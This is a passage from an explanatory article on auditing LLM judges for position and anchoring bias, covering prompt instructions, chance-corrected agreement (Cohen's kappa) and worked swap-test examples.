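The simplest remedy is to tell the judge to ignore the bias, but the effects are hard to predict. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, tested such instructions on pairs of options. In *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, Padolsey reports that eight models together chose the second option about 61% of the time. When the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)", an instruction to avoid position bias increased the preference for the second option by more than 5 percentage points. In another set-up that had been more balanced, such an instruction led the judge to choose option A only 26.6% of the time, an imbalance about as large as that of Mistral Large 3 in Mazur's benchmark.

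The same instruction had different effects with other labels. Padolsey reports no margins of error for these figures, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain. But the figures are consistent with other evidence that an instruction can't replace a balanced design. Wang, Zhang and Choi also used prompts that instructed the judge to avoid position bias, and Llama-3.1-8B still gave inconsistent verdicts on many pairs. Warnings against relying on prior scores also had mixed results.

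Replacing letter labels with neutral ones, such as arbitrary ID codes, reduced the preference by 4 to 7 points in Padolsey's tests. This adds no overhead and is worth doing, but the preference often remained noticeable.

### Auditing a judge

In October 2026, Google published guidance on auditing AI judges. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) lists three checks: scoring the same output several times, comparing the judge with human experts, and using at least two different models or a separate evaluator for each criterion. The guidance mentions position bias, but these checks won't reliably find it. Repeated scoring keeps the order fixed, overall agreement with experts can stay the same while individual verdicts flip, and two models may favour the same position. Stable verdicts can also rest on faulty reasoning, according to *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala,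 2026).

Google recommends measures of agreement that correct for chance, and Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) likewise criticize the use of raw agreement in their study of 21 judges. An example shows why. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias* reports that 14 models, judging feedback on faulty Python programs, recognized over 96% of correct outputs but caught under 25% of incorrect ones. Suppose a judge performs exactly at these limits and 90% of the outputs are correct. It agrees with the experts 88.9% of the time, slightly less than a program that approves everything (90%). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

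κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The judge approves 93.9% of outputs, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.939 + 0.1 × 0.061 = 85.1%. Its kappa is about 0.25, while the program that approves everything has a kappa of 0.

An audit for position bias is a swap test on the evaluator's own material. Suppose a judge compares 400 pairs of answers in both orders. It picks the same answer both times on 280 pairs, whichever answer comes first on 90, and whichever comes second on 30.

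- The flip rate is (90 + 30) / 400 = 30%, with a margin of error of about 4.5 points.
- The judge picks the first-shown answer once in each of the 280 consistent pairs and twice in each of the 90, or 460 times in 800 verdicts. That is 57.5%.
- A candidate's win rate is (90 − 30) / 400 = 15 points higher in the first slot than in the second, with a margin of error of about 5 points.
- If neither slot had an advantage, a split at least as uneven as 90 to 30 would occur about once in 26 million audits.

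As in any swap test, the evaluator should also repeat some pairs in the same order. The slot bias here is too large to use a fixed order, and the tie rule would turn the 120 inconsistent pairs into ties.

A test for planted anchors changes only the anchor. The judge scores each of 200 answers in two fresh conversations, once with a high prior score and once with a low one. Suppose 22 answers pass only with the high score and 4 pass only with the low one. The pass rate is then (22 − 4) / 200 = 9 percentage points higher with the high score. If the anchor had no effect, a split this uneven would occur in about one in 1,900 tests. A third version without the prior-score field shows whether its presence matters, and a fourth with an irrelevant number shows whether any number has a similar effect.

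For a claim inside the text, the evaluator can create two versions, adding the same sentence to answer x in one and to answer y in the other, and judge each version in both orders. The table gives invented win rates for x.

| Which answer has the claim | x first | x second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 70% | 54% | 62% |
| y | 60% | 44% | 52% |

Averaging across orders removes the slot's 16-point effect but leaves the claim's 10-point effect. The test takes four calls per pair, so 400 pairs need 1,600 calls. When more features vary at once, such as length and task, a regression can estimate their effects together. The UK AI Security Institute's *Skewed Score* provides a statistical framework for this, so researchers can assess the judge in the same analysis that answers their main question.
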